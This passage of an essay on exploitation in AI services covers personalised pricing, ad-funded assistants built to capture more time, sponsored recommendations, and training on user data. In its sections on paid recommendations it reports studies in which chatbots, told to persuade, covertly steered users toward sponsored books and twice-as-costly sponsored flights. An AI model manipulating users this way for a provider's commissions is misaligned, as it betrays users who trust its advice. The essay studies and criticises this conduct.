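If she learned how the provider had set its price, she might look for a rival or use a shopping agent of her own. She might also ask the student to buy the check for her at $9. Locke observed that a merchant who sells corn below the going rate may only be giving his profit to people who will resell it. Resale also makes it hard to keep charging buyers different prices for the same goods, but a provider can limit resale by restricting each check to one person's account and tax number.

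Disclosure does not help the architect if she cannot switch to a rival provider or disguise herself. She would know why she was paying $29 but would still pay it. Moriarty's remedy makes the process fairer, but anyone who thinks $19 is the fair price will say the provider still owes her $10.

Setting prices for each buyer could also make people warier. If reading about an illness or searching for a last-minute flight might raise a price, people have a reason to hide ordinary behaviour, which would burden them even if they never bought anything. Keeping the practice secret doesn't remove that burden, since people who merely suspect it have the same reason to be careful.

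Having to explain a price might at least deter the worst practices. A provider could tell the architect without much embarrassment that professionals pay more than students, but would find it harder to tell a passenger that his fare went up because his phone was nearly dead. Vrousalis's earlier test for respect was whether each side could state its reasons without cause for shame. That test would distinguish these two cases even if the architect and the passenger paid the same amount.

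### What sellers are doing

The evidence that companies personalise prices is thinner than the public debate suggests. *Personalized Pricing* (Sechrest, 2024) reports that in July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, to explain their part in what it called surveillance pricing. In January 2025, FTC staff published initial findings about the firms that sell pricing tools. The firms had at least 250 clients, and their tools could use details such as a shopper's location, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts. But the staff illustrated the tools with hypothetical examples, so the findings show how sellers could personalise prices but not how often they do.

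In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative reported on price tests at Instacart, a grocery delivery company. Their 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and didn't use personal data. It ended the tests that month.

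If Instacart was right, these prices were random rather than personalised. They break Locke's rule against discrimination, since Thomas pays more than Richard for the same eggs, but nobody pays more because of who he is. A seller can, however, use random prices to develop personalised ones. Dubé and Misra started with random prices because a seller has to see how different people respond to different prices before it can predict what each will pay.

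Smalley reports that New York's city council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company, who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low because they might have no other way home. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) describes another case the council cited, in which the price of a television rose from $499.99 to $599.99 once the customer had driven into the store's car park. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine more companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data. Smalley notes that many people suspect grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies of widespread personalised pricing, but that public evidence is limited. None of these cases involves the price of an AI subscription.

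### Disclosure laws and bans

New York State has taken roughly Moriarty's approach. Since November 2025, companies that use algorithms and personal data to set a customer's price have generally had to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." According to *FTC oversight hearing* (2026), by April 2026 there were more than 60 bills in state legislatures that would ban personalised prices or require companies to disclose them.

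The FTC proposed something similar for the whole country in August 2026. Its draft policy would treat personalised pricing as a likely violation of existing consumer law if customers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their data and the seller doesn't clearly tell them otherwise. Sellers would have to explain the basis for the price and the types of data they used. Calling a price "exclusive" would probably be misleading, but explaining that it came from the customer's purchase history might be enough. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) notes that the FTC admits Congress hasn't given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances.

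In most of the FTC's examples, a company charges people more because they need the product more. A food delivery company charges more to people who probably can't leave home, a grocer charges a household more for milk because several children live there, and a ride-hailing company raises the fare to a hospital when its data suggests an emergency. Someone having a heart attack might value the ride at thousands of dollars, so a $60 fare would leave him with nearly all of the surplus. The $60 fare would still be hard to defend if the company normally charged $15 and had raised the price because of his heart attack. Telling him the reason wouldn't help much, since he can't shop around. In a footnote, the FTC declines for now to say whether personalised prices can still be unfair when they are fully disclosed.

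New York City's council went further on 12 November 2026, when it passed a bill, 44 to 5, that would bar businesses from using algorithms and personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing, even if they disclose it. The bill sets fines of up to $1,000 per violation and would take effect a year after becoming law, but the mayor had not signed it by mid-November. New York State's legislature passed a ban in June, which the governor had not signed by then either. Seattle passed a similar ban in October, and Smalley reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have bans.

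The city's bill makes exceptions for discounts that sellers clearly disclose. Customers can join loyalty schemes that reward their past purchases. A business can offer lower prices to students or veterans who volunteer their status, but it can't infer from someone's browsing that she is a student. The bill also exempts insurance and prices based on credit reports.

A rule that allows discounts and forbids surcharges needs a normal price for comparison. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, told the FTC that many retailers personalise prices in order to lower them, and suggested judging a price against the retailer's real internal baseline. But a seller can raise its baseline. If the tax-check provider lists its service at $30, then $29, $19 and $9 all become discounts. The city's bill partly avoids this problem by limiting how sellers may decide who gets a discount, whatever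 they call the normal price.

### Whether a ban would help the buyers

Suppose the provider has to stop setting personalised prices for its tax check. It could go back to charging everyone $20, or charge $9 to students who prove their status and $20 to everyone else. A stricter law could instead cap the price at $8.

| Rule | Architect's gain | Nurse's gain | Student's gain | Profit before building costs |
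|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule ($29, $19 and $9) | $1 | $1 | $1 | $45 |
| One price for all ($20) | $10 | $0 | No sale | $32 |
| One price with a student rate ($20 or $9) | $10 | $0 | $1 | $37 |
| Price cap ($8) | $22 | $12 | $2 | $12 |

The complete ban helps the architect and costs the other two buyers a dollar each. If she is the richest of the three, a law meant to protect consumers moves money to the one who needs it least. Allowing a student rate gets the student his dollar back without the provider studying anyone's browsing.

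A ban can even leave every buyer worse off. If the architect would pay $40 instead of $30, the provider's best single price is $40, which earns it $36 from her alone. She gains nothing, and the nurse and the student go without. With personalised prices of $39, $19 and $9, each of them would gain a dollar.

A ban on personalised prices looks better when people would pay more because they are in trouble. If a ride-hailing company can't charge more for an emergency, it probably won't raise every fare to what a heart attack victim would pay, because it would lose most of its other customers. The victim would then pay the ordinary fare. This suggests banning prices based on signs of need or distress, even where other personalised prices remain legal. But a company could respond by refusing emergency trips that cost more to provide, so the rule might have to let it charge for those extra costs.

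The $8 cap, like a cap on the translator's fee, relies on the idea that a monopolist would rather lower its price than lose the sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reasoning to Wertheimer. At $8, the provider still makes $4 on each check, so it has a reason to keep selling to all three buyers.

A ban on personalised prices uses Wertheimer's mechanism less effectively. It requires equal prices but not low ones, so the provider can comply by no longer serving the student. The ban is closer to Locke's rule against discrimination than his rule against extortion. It is largely unnecessary where the architect can easily switch to a cheaper rival, because no provider could keep her price at $29 for long.

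Either kind of rule can prevent the provider from recovering the cost of building the service. If the service cost $30 to build, the provider can recover that with a single price of $20 but not with the cap. If it cost $40, the provider can recover that only with fully personalised prices. So a regulator who sees a profit of $45 on three checks needs to know what the service cost to build before deciding that the provider can afford a cap.

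Wood's alternative to interference is redistribution, which here could mean giving the buyers another option. Suppose the government offers a simple, free tax check worth half as much to each of them as the provider's. The architect would then pay at most $15 for the better check, the nurse at most $10 and the student at most $5. If the provider charges the architect $14 and the nurse $9, and the student uses the free check, they gain $16, $11 and $5 respectively. All three do better than they would under the ban, even though the provider can still personalise its prices.

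Somebody has to pay for the free check, and the provider's profit falls to $15, which may be too little to justify building a better check. The government might accept this if the free version is good enough for most people. The result would be worse if the better check regularly caught costly errors that the free one missed.

Giving people money is a less reliable form of redistribution when sellers can see their finances. Suppose the student can spare only $10 for the check, although it would save him $25. If he received a $10 grant, the provider might raise his quote from $9 to $19 and collect the whole grant. If he could use the free check, he would pay the provider only for something better.

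## Services paid for with attention

A provider that charges a user no money may still take too much of her time. Suppose a woman uses a free assistant that shows advertisements. Its help is worth $12 a month to her, and she spends five hours a month on it. Her next-best use of that time is worth $1 an hour to her, so she gains $7 a month. Advertisers pay the provider $1.80 for each hour she spends, or $9 a month. Serving her costs the provider $4, so it gains $5.

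The provider then redesigns the assistant. Its answers get longer, and each one ends by offering her something else to look at. She now uses it for eight hours a month, and the extra three hours are worth nothing to her.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a month | 5 | 8 |
| User's gain | $7 | $4 |
| Provider's gain | $5 | $10.40 |
| Joint gain | $12 | $14.40 |
| User's share | 58% | 28% |

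Both of them still benefit, but she has lost $3 a month and her share of the gain has fallen by more than half.

Her complaint can't just be about her share. If the design had stayed the same and advertisers had started paying $5 an hour, the provider would have gained $21 a month and her share would have dropped to 25%, but she would have lost nothing. The translator's provider takes any extra dollar from the user, whereas here the money comes from advertisers. The provider's first $5 takes nothing from the user, because she needs those five hours to get the help she came for.

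She has a better complaint about the other three hours. The old design is an obvious baseline for a fair deal, like yesterday's price for the snow shovel, and the provider was already making money from it. The provider could reply that the new design raises their joint gain by $2.40. It could offer her the old design for a fee, but it would want at least $5.40 to replace the lost advertising, and she would pay at most $3. This shows that the provider gains more from the new design than she loses, but not that she should bear the whole loss. If the provider added features worth $3 a month to her, she would be no worse off than before, and it could still come out ahead.

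Her complaint would be weaker if the provider needed the money. If serving her cost $12 a month, the provider would lose $3 on the old design and make $2.40 on the new one. The money from her three wasted hours might then keep the free assistant running.

Whether she has consented to the new design depends partly on why she spends the extra time. If she has to read through padding to get the help, it now takes eight hours instead of five, and she accepts those terms each month she stays. If the suggestions merely tempt her, she could still get the full $12 of help in five hours. Ferguson could say in both cases that she has waived her complaint, provided she knows what she is giving up. But nobody tells her how many hours she spends, and she may not notice the increase.

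She could also be wrong about what her time is worth. If an hour is worth $1.50 to her, she gains $4.50 a month from the old design and nothing from the new one. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, doubt that a single scale of value can capture how well someone's life is going. They call a benefit weak if it only lets a person do something trivial that she couldn't do before, such as playing music through a smart speaker without picking up her phone. A meaningful benefit improves her basic capabilities or helps her pursue plans she cares about. By this standard, the assistant could leave the woman worse off in a way the table doesn't show, if it saves her minor chores but the extra hours take up evenings she used to spend learning the cello.

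### Leaving alone and leaving together

The $7 and $4 measure the woman's position against how she would fare if she alone gave up the assistant. Experiments on social media show that the answer can change if everyone gives up a service together.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured what TikTok and Instagram are worth to American college students, using choices with real money at stake. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked the same question if other students at their university were leaving too. Finally, they asked whether students would need to be paid to accept the deactivation of everyone's accounts, including their own, or would pay to make it happen. According to the 2023 version of the paper, they truthfully told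 students that they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives these averages for TikTok users.

| Comparison | Value of four weeks of TikTok |
|---|---|
| Staying instead of leaving, while others stay | $55 |
| Staying instead of leaving, while others leave | $39 |
| Everyone staying instead of everyone leaving | −$24 |

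The average user would want $55 to quit TikTok by herself but would pay $24 for the whole campus to quit. So being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse for her than a campus where nobody has it. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished would disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

In the 2023 version, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because their platform existed. Students put the chance of a mass Instagram deactivation at about 45%. This doubt might have made their answers less serious, but those who thought the deactivation more likely valued the platform even less. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where people lose little if others have the app and they don't. Maps kept a large positive value, so the result for social media doesn't seem to come from how the questions were asked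 or from a general dislike of technology companies.

There are therefore two no-deal baselines. TikTok leaves the average user $55 better off than if only she quit, but $24 worse off than if everyone did. The company can fairly point out that the first comparison describes her actual choice, since she can't make anyone else leave. It is the right one for deciding whether to keep her account. The second seems more relevant to what the company has done to her, because its product is the reason that living without an account is unpleasant.

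The results also weaken the nonworseness argument as a defence of such platforms. That argument applies only to deals that make nobody else worse off, and each new account makes life a little worse for people without one.

But a company isn't necessarily exploiting its users just because they wish its product didn't exist. In the researchers' surveys, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would prefer a world without those brands, and 91% of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. It would be odd to conclude that Rolex exploits its customers, since much of the pressure to own such things comes from other buyers, and a company may have done nothing to increase it.

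The charge of exploitation is more plausible when a company makes people who don't use its product worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that appear when iPhone users text with people who have other phones. The stigma of green bubbles can push teenagers into buying an iPhone without making the iPhone any better. An AI provider could do something similar by making documents awkward to open without its assistant. A user who then signed up would still be better off than if she refused, but partly because the provider had made refusing worse.

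Some evidence suggests the same trap exists with AI. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60. Parents' offers rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI freely scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning once they lost access to it. Reading this made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning but hardly changed what they would pay. Yet 57% of them said they would prefer a world where no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

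Unlike the social media study, this one asked about a world without AI in a survey question, with no money at stake. Schoolwork is also unusually competitive, since a student's marks matter partly relative to other students' marks. But many jobs are competitive too. Suppose AI has pushed down what all translators can charge, which costs our translator $30 a month. She is still $10 better off than if she alone gave up her assistant, but $20 worse off than if no translator had one. Her clients pay less, so at least part of what translators lose goes to them.

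This makes the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues harder to interpret. They asked people about giving up AI tools individually, not about everyone giving them up. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the median payment users would accept to go a month without AI more than tripled. The tools improved in that time, which probably explains much of the rise, but going without them while others have them may also have become harder. An assistant is probably more like a map than like TikTok for someone who wants help with recipes, but it may be more like TikTok for a student whose classmates all have one.

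### What engagement measures

A provider can easily count the hours a user spends, but it can't see the $12 or the dollar an hour. The redesign looks like a success when judged by hours. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, argues that clicks, likes and viewing time are poor evidence of what people value. He cites research on mental health apps, whose developers often measure success by how frequently and how long people use them. Those figures don't show how someone felt about the app or whether anything changed in the rest of her life.

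The same problem affects evidence that users accept advertisements. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that the company's advertising trial had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. People might leave an advertisement on the screen because they find it useful or because they have learned to ignore it.

White thinks the common criticism that apps hijack people's attention goes too far. If it were right, the woman would never really have chosen her extra three hours. The hijacking theory assumes that attention follows either a person's own goals or whatever is most eye-catching, and that apps get attention by being eye-catching. White points to research suggesting that attention also depends on what people have found rewarding in the past and on what they care about. On his view, people can look away from an app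 but may lose the motivation to do so.

White explains this with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, in which a simple measure replaces the richer value it was supposed to track. Someone buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy, and ends up caring about the number of steps. If the woman's assistant congratulated her on using it 40 days in a row, she might start to care about the streak. White also cites work by Carroll and colleagues showing that training recommender systems for long-term engagement can reward them for shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

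This makes it harder to tell whether she is better off. Suppose that after a year with the new design she thinks the extra hours are worth $1 each. By that valuation, she again gains $7 instead of losing out. That would be a real improvement if the assistant had introduced her to a subject she now loves. But if she only wants to keep up her streak, her old valuation seems a better guide to how the design has affected her.

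White's evidence for the link between reward and attention comes partly from a laboratory task in which people learned to associate a colour with money and were later distracted by the colour. He acknowledges that this task is very different from life online. The evidence makes his account plausible but doesn't show how many users' values have changed.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began its advertising trial on 9 February 2026 with logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. The more expensive plans have no advertisements, so people on Go give OpenAI both money and attention. OpenAI states that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels them as sponsored and separates them from the answer, and that they can't appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. It also doesn't show them to anyone who says they are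 under 18 or who it predicts is under 18.

The number of advertisers on ChatGPT grew about fivefold between late August and October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a custom language model infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction among advertisers.

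OpenAI is also finding new places for advertisements. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a format with product pictures and illustrated it with advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports that the company was testing advertisements shown while ChatGPT processes a request. If the woman would be waiting anyway, an advertisement shown then hardly burdens her and helps to pay for the service. But a provider that earns money while people wait has less reason to shorten the wait.

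Her provider earns much more from her than OpenAI seems to earn from a typical user. In August, OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, although many users weren't seeing advertisements. According to Search Engine Journal, buyers in the first American trial were quoted about $60 for 1,000 views. At that price, a provider would have to show 30 advertisements an hour to earn $1.80. So the old design already assumes a lot of advertising, and the example is better read as showing where the business could go than as describing ChatGPT in 2026.

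Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the plan by saying that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it. That is a good argument for a free version with advertisements, but it doesn't settle how much of users' time that version should take or whether advertisers should be able to influence its advice.

### Recommendations that someone has paid for

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a large catalogue of real Kindle titles. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

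Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of those guesses that were right, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
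| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving the books to the top of a list made little difference, whether people used search or chat. Persuasion made a large difference, and the results were similar for all five models. Fewer than a quarter of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade noticed any bias.

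Whether this persuasion made anyone worse off is less clear. Participants could swap their book for $1, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and about one point in the search group. Most people who had kept a sponsored book still wanted it.

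The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest, and they cost participants nothing extra. A real sponsor, though, may pay for promotion because its product is a bad buy. In one study of 23 leading models, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the company running the assistant gently encouraged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated that study's central tests on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, with broadly similar results.

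The follow-up also found that a short request for a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, on average, in the open-source models and to zero in the two from OpenAI. A traveller who knows this can protect herself, but she has to suspect the assistant first, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants suspected nothing.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's advertisements are separate from its answers, unlike the advertising in these studies. If that is true, the closest comparison is the chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. That chatbot had little effect on what people chose.

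### Whether an assistant owes its user loyalty

Suppose the woman asks her assistant to recommend headphones. If she searched by herself, she would find a pair that leaves her $20 better off. The best pair for her costs $100 and is worth $160 to her. The assistant recommends another pair that is also worth $160 to her but costs $125, because its manufacturer pays the provider a $15 commission.

| | Her gain |
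|---|---|
| She searches by herself | $20 |
| She takes the commission-driven advice | $35 |
| She gets the best advice available | $60 |

The recommendation left her $15 better off than her own search would have. She could hardly complain about a salesman in the manufacturer's shop suggesting the same pair and not mentioning a cheaper rival, but she would feel betrayed if she had asked an independent adviser who was secretly taking the commission.

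In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that what we should expect of an AI system depends on the role it plays. They imagine a chatbot telling a lonely, depressed user that it can't discuss personal matters. That reply would be badly wrong from an app that screens people for mental health problems, but reasonable from a maths tutor or a sales agent. They also note that the AI's provider shapes what looks like a conversation between two parties.

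Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, think AI assistants should have the same duty as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers to put their clients' interests first. They call a system loyal to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes any remaining conflicts obvious and gives priority to the user. A loyal assistant could in principle do better than a human adviser, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But its provider has its own interests and receives any commission.

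If the assistant owes her loyalty, her moral baseline is the outcome she would get with the best advice. She is $15 better off than with no deal, but $25 worse off than with the best advice. Coercive offers have the same structure, although nobody has pressured her here. The provider can't defend itself by saying she gained from the advice, just as a financial adviser can't defend a bad pension by saying it beat keeping the money under a mattress.

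The provider might reply that she pays nothing for the advice and has no right to an independent adviser. Many free product-review websites earn commissions from the shops they link to. The reply seems right but incomplete. Answering someone's questions doesn't by itself create a duty of loyalty, and a passenger using an airline's own assistant should expect it to favour the airline.

But a provider can take on a duty of loyalty by inviting people to rely on it. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". Letting a commission shape those answers would break that promise, even if a free assistant would otherwise owe its users no loyalty. The provider in the example takes on a similar duty if it advertises impartial help, but the user has much less to complain about if it calls its product a shopping guide paid for by manufacturers.

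If the sponsored headphones are just as good and just as cheap as the best alternative, the user loses nothing. Yet many people would object to a doctor who secretly took money to prescribe one of two equally good drugs. The payment gives the doctor a reason to keep prescribing that drug even when the other would be better, and the patient can't tell when that happens. This objection is about trust, and it doesn't depend on how the parties divide the gains.

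### Whether disclosure is enough

The most natural reply is that the provider only has to tell her about the commission. She could then discount the advice, ask for other options or decide that she doesn't care. Disclosure fits Ferguson's view, because someone who knows about the commission and buys the headphones anyway has more plausibly consented. It also allows free services funded by commissions.

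Aguirre and colleagues think that disclosure rarely works. If companies can choose where to put the information, they will bury it in terms of use that nobody reads. If the law makes them display it prominently, people will see so many notices that they start ignoring them, as they have with privacy pop-ups in Europe.

Salvi and colleagues' results give this worry some support. The warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Even with the labels, participants were poor at identifying which books the chatbot had promoted.

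A defender of disclosure could argue that people may have seen the labels and taken a book anyway because they liked the sound of it. The books were free and no worse than the others, so people had little reason to choose differently because of a label. Labels might matter more when the sponsored flight costs twice as much. But after the researchers explained what had happened, the share of people keeping their book fell as much in the labelled group as in the other groups that had faced persuasion. If people had already learned from the labels everything that mattered to them, the explanation should have changed fewer minds.

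What the provider discloses probably matters more than whether it discloses anything. From "We may earn a commission," the woman learns that the advice could be biased, but not by how much. She needs to know that a similar pair costs $25 less. A provider that tells her this has largely given her the loyal advice she wanted, and may lose its commission as a result. Requesting a table has a similar effect for flights, and a provider could show such comparisons without being asked.

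This suggests that disclosure is enough when the user can easily find out what the adviser has left out. She can check the price of headphones in a minute, but advice about insurance or a mortgage is much harder to check, and people often ask an assistant about these because they can't judge the options themselves.

### The advertisers' side

Tim Hwang, who has written about the economics of online advertising, thinks advertisers get very little for their money. According to White's summary of Hwang's evidence, online advertisements have little or no effect on most people. A 2009 study found that about 8% of users made 85% of clicks, and most clicks come from loyal customers who would probably have bought the product anyway. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44% of viewers clicked on them, compared with less than 1% today. White adds that about a third of clicks on display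 advertisements are accidental or come from bots.

If Hwang is right that the advertisements are worthless, users get free services at the expense of the advertisers, who then have a better claim than users to being exploited.

| | Five hours | Eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| User | $7 | $4 |
| Provider | $5 | $10.40 |
| Advertisers | −$9 | −$14.40 |
| Total | $3 | $0 |

Under the old design, the assistant still does some good overall, because it gives the woman $12 of help at a cost of $5 in time and $4 in computing. Under the new design, the time and computing cost as much as the help is worth. The provider's extra profit comes entirely from the advertisers, who lose $5.40 more, while the woman loses another $3.

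Advertisers who lose money overall aren't victims of mutually beneficial exploitation, since they would be better off with no deal. They may just have made a bad purchase. Large companies can test for themselves whether advertising works, and they are free not to buy it. A small business, such as a bakery, that relies on the provider's figures is in a weaker position, especially if the provider knows that many of the clicks it charges for are accidental. Advertisers may also pass the cost on to their customers, including many users of free assistants.

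Hwang's evidence is mostly about banners and similar formats, and conversation may be different. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when a chatbot persuaded them as when they used search, while listing the books first had very little effect. An advertisement kept separate from the provider's answers is therefore safer for users but may be worth less to advertisers. If advertisers notice this, they will probably offer more for a place inside the answer, and a provider that depends on their money will find it harder to keep its promise to users.

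Users can have a complaint even if Hwang is right about every format. The woman loses her three hours whether or not she ever buys anything advertised, because the provider gets paid for showing her the advertisements.

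## Services paid for with data

Suppose a provider gives ten million people a free assistant without advertisements and trains its next model on their conversations. The assistant is worth $10 a month to each of them, after allowing for the privacy they give up. The provider spends $3 a month on each user, $2 to serve them and $1 to prepare their conversations for training. The better model earns the provider an extra $50 million a month, or $5 per user.

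One of these users might ask for a share of that money. But if he alone switched training off, the next model would not be measurably different, and the provider would still earn its $50 million. The provider would lose the $50 million if all ten million users switched it off.

### One piece of a jigsaw

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that digital companies may exploit their users as a group even if individual users have little to complain about. The companies they discuss use AI to analyse people's data and influence what they do, mainly through advertisements and recommendations. Benn and Lazar define exploitation as intentionally taking advantage of an imbalance in knowledge, power or resources to offer terms that the other party accepts but would never accept on a more equal footing. The imbalance has to affect the bargain. Google is far more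 powerful than an engineer it wants to hire, but if she has other good offers, she doesn't have to accept worse terms.

Benn and Lazar doubt that an individual user fits this definition, even though the company knows much more than he does about what it can do with his data. They suggest that users are like millions of people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw, with many copies of every piece. A collector buys a full set without telling the sellers what the finished puzzle is worth, then spends a lot of money and ingenuity putting it together. He could have managed without any particular seller, so it is hard to say that he exploited any one of them. Benn and Lazar reject a comparison with someone who unknowingly owns a masterpiece and sells it to an art collector for almost nothing, because the painting is valuable by itself. They think the popular comparison between data and oil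 fails similarly, because even a bucket of oil is worth something.

Benn and Lazar also doubt that the data is the user's to sell. A record of someone's clicks is about both the user and the service, and both helped create it. They therefore treat the data as part of the surplus that the user and the service must divide, not as something the user brings to the bargain.

Both points are weaker for conversations with a chatbot. Benn and Lazar allow that people may have a stronger claim to data that they produced by themselves or would reasonably want to keep private, and many conversations contain both kinds. Some users' conversations may also be worth paying for. AI companies hire professionals to write and correct training material, and a translator who fixes her AI assistant's mistakes all day does similar work for free. But the provider could probably get similar corrections from thousands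 of other translators, so she still has little bargaining power.

### Users as a single party

Benn and Lazar think the complaint becomes much stronger if we treat all users as one party and all the companies as the other. Together, users supply something the companies need. Unlike most users, the companies understand its value and can act with a plan. Benn and Lazar argue that users would demand a better deal if they could coordinate.

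The better deal would cover wealth, knowledge and power. The companies keep most of the wealth, and users get free services. The companies also learn things that could help everyone, such as how people's movements spread a disease, but elected governments see this information only on the companies' terms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, executives at Apple and Google decided how to balance privacy against public health. Benn and Lazar think this control over what can be learned from data matters more than the money.

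Benn and Lazar add that the companies keep users divided by personalising feeds, which leaves people with less information in common and makes it harder for them to organise, and by encouraging everyone to see privacy as a personal choice. The claim about feeds is uncertain, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some researchers doubt that people live in separate information bubbles.

Treating users as a party to the bargain raises a problem. Benn and Lazar's definition requires an agreement, but they say that users accepted these terms "by accident and without coordination", and ten million people who each clicked a button haven't obviously agreed to anything as a group. A lack of coordination also isn't enough for exploitation. A bakery's customers could get cheaper bread if they all threatened to stay away, but nobody thinks that their failure to do so means the bakery exploits them.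 Benn and Lazar can answer that these customers don't need to organise because they can go to another bakery. They would then need a reason to think that competition protects people who pay with data less well than people who buy bread.

### Whether free access is fair payment

The companies can reply that users already get a fair return. Benn and Lazar accept this reply for individual users and add that free services help people with little money. The reply also works fairly well for users as a group.

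In our example, the ten million users gain $100 million a month and the provider makes $20 million after its costs, so users keep 83% of the joint gain. If fairness required equal shares, users would owe the provider $40 million a month. If fairness allowed the provider only to cover its costs, it would be taking $2 a month too much from each user. In a competitive market, the provider would pay users the value their own individual conversations add, which is practically nothing.

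The survey of American AI users described at the beginning suggests that real users also keep most of the gain. But it measured what AI tools are worth to people and did not separate out what their data is worth to the companies. It also leaves out the losses to translators and others whose work the systems learn to do. A translator who shares her corrections helps reveal how all translators work, which may lower what her colleagues can charge.

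The reply is less convincing about knowledge and power. If the provider paid every user $2 a month, it would give up its whole profit but still decide alone what to learn from ten million people's conversations. It might notice a new illness or a wave of redundancies before any public body did, and have no duty to tell anyone.

This complaint is real, but it isn't clearly about exploitation. A supermarket chain knows a great deal about what a country eats, and we might want health officials to have that information without thinking the chain exploits its shoppers. The charge of exploitation fits better if the company uses its knowledge to get more out of the same people, for example by setting their prices. Otherwise, we could more simply call the problem unaccountable power.

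### Exploitation without an exploited individual

Philosophers distinguish *transactional* exploitation, which happens in a particular exchange, from *structural* exploitation, in which the rules of a system unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises applied philosophers for often defining exploitation so narrowly that structural injustice has no bearing on why exploitation is wrong. The criticism applies to writers who look only at how two people divide a surplus, but not to Steiner, whose account depends on an earlier injustice, or to Roemer, who asks whether a whole group would do better by withdrawing with its share of the assets.

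In *Structural Exploitation* (2011), Zwolinski asks whether sweatshop labour could be wrong because of unjust political and economic institutions rather than the deal between owner and workers. He thinks background injustice should matter fairly little in judging whether a particular employer is exploitative. On that view, someone could object to the rules that let AI companies gather so much data without accusing any company of exploiting its users.

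Kuch, in *The market, competition, and structural exploitation*, blames competition. For him, exploitation is structural if three conditions hold.

1. People exploit others significantly and often.
2. This pattern results from the rules and mechanisms of the institution they are acting in.
3. They brought moral commitments with them into the institution, so we can't explain the pattern by saying that they were selfish from the start.

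Kuch argues that a firm under pressure may copy a rival's sharp practice to survive, and that each such step makes the next seem more acceptable. Selling a cheap printer that needs expensive ink may be trivial in a single sale, but he thinks the practice matters once it becomes routine, because it shapes what people see as normal.

AI companies face this kind of pressure, since a more scrupulous provider may lose customers to a rival that gets a better model by training on conversations. But Kuch's first condition requires many individual cases of exploitation, even if each is slight. His account would cover a bank that rounds every balance down by a cent, since each customer loses a cent that belongs to her. It doesn't show how a company could exploit a group without wronging any of its members.

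That requires a claim that belongs to the group. Suppose a village owns a spring in common, and a company gets permission to drain it by giving each villager a cup of coffee. No villager individually owned any of the water, so none can complain that the company underpaid for his share. The village can still complain that it lost its spring. Ferguson's argument that consent waives a complaint doesn't help the company much, because a villager can't waive a claim that isn't his.

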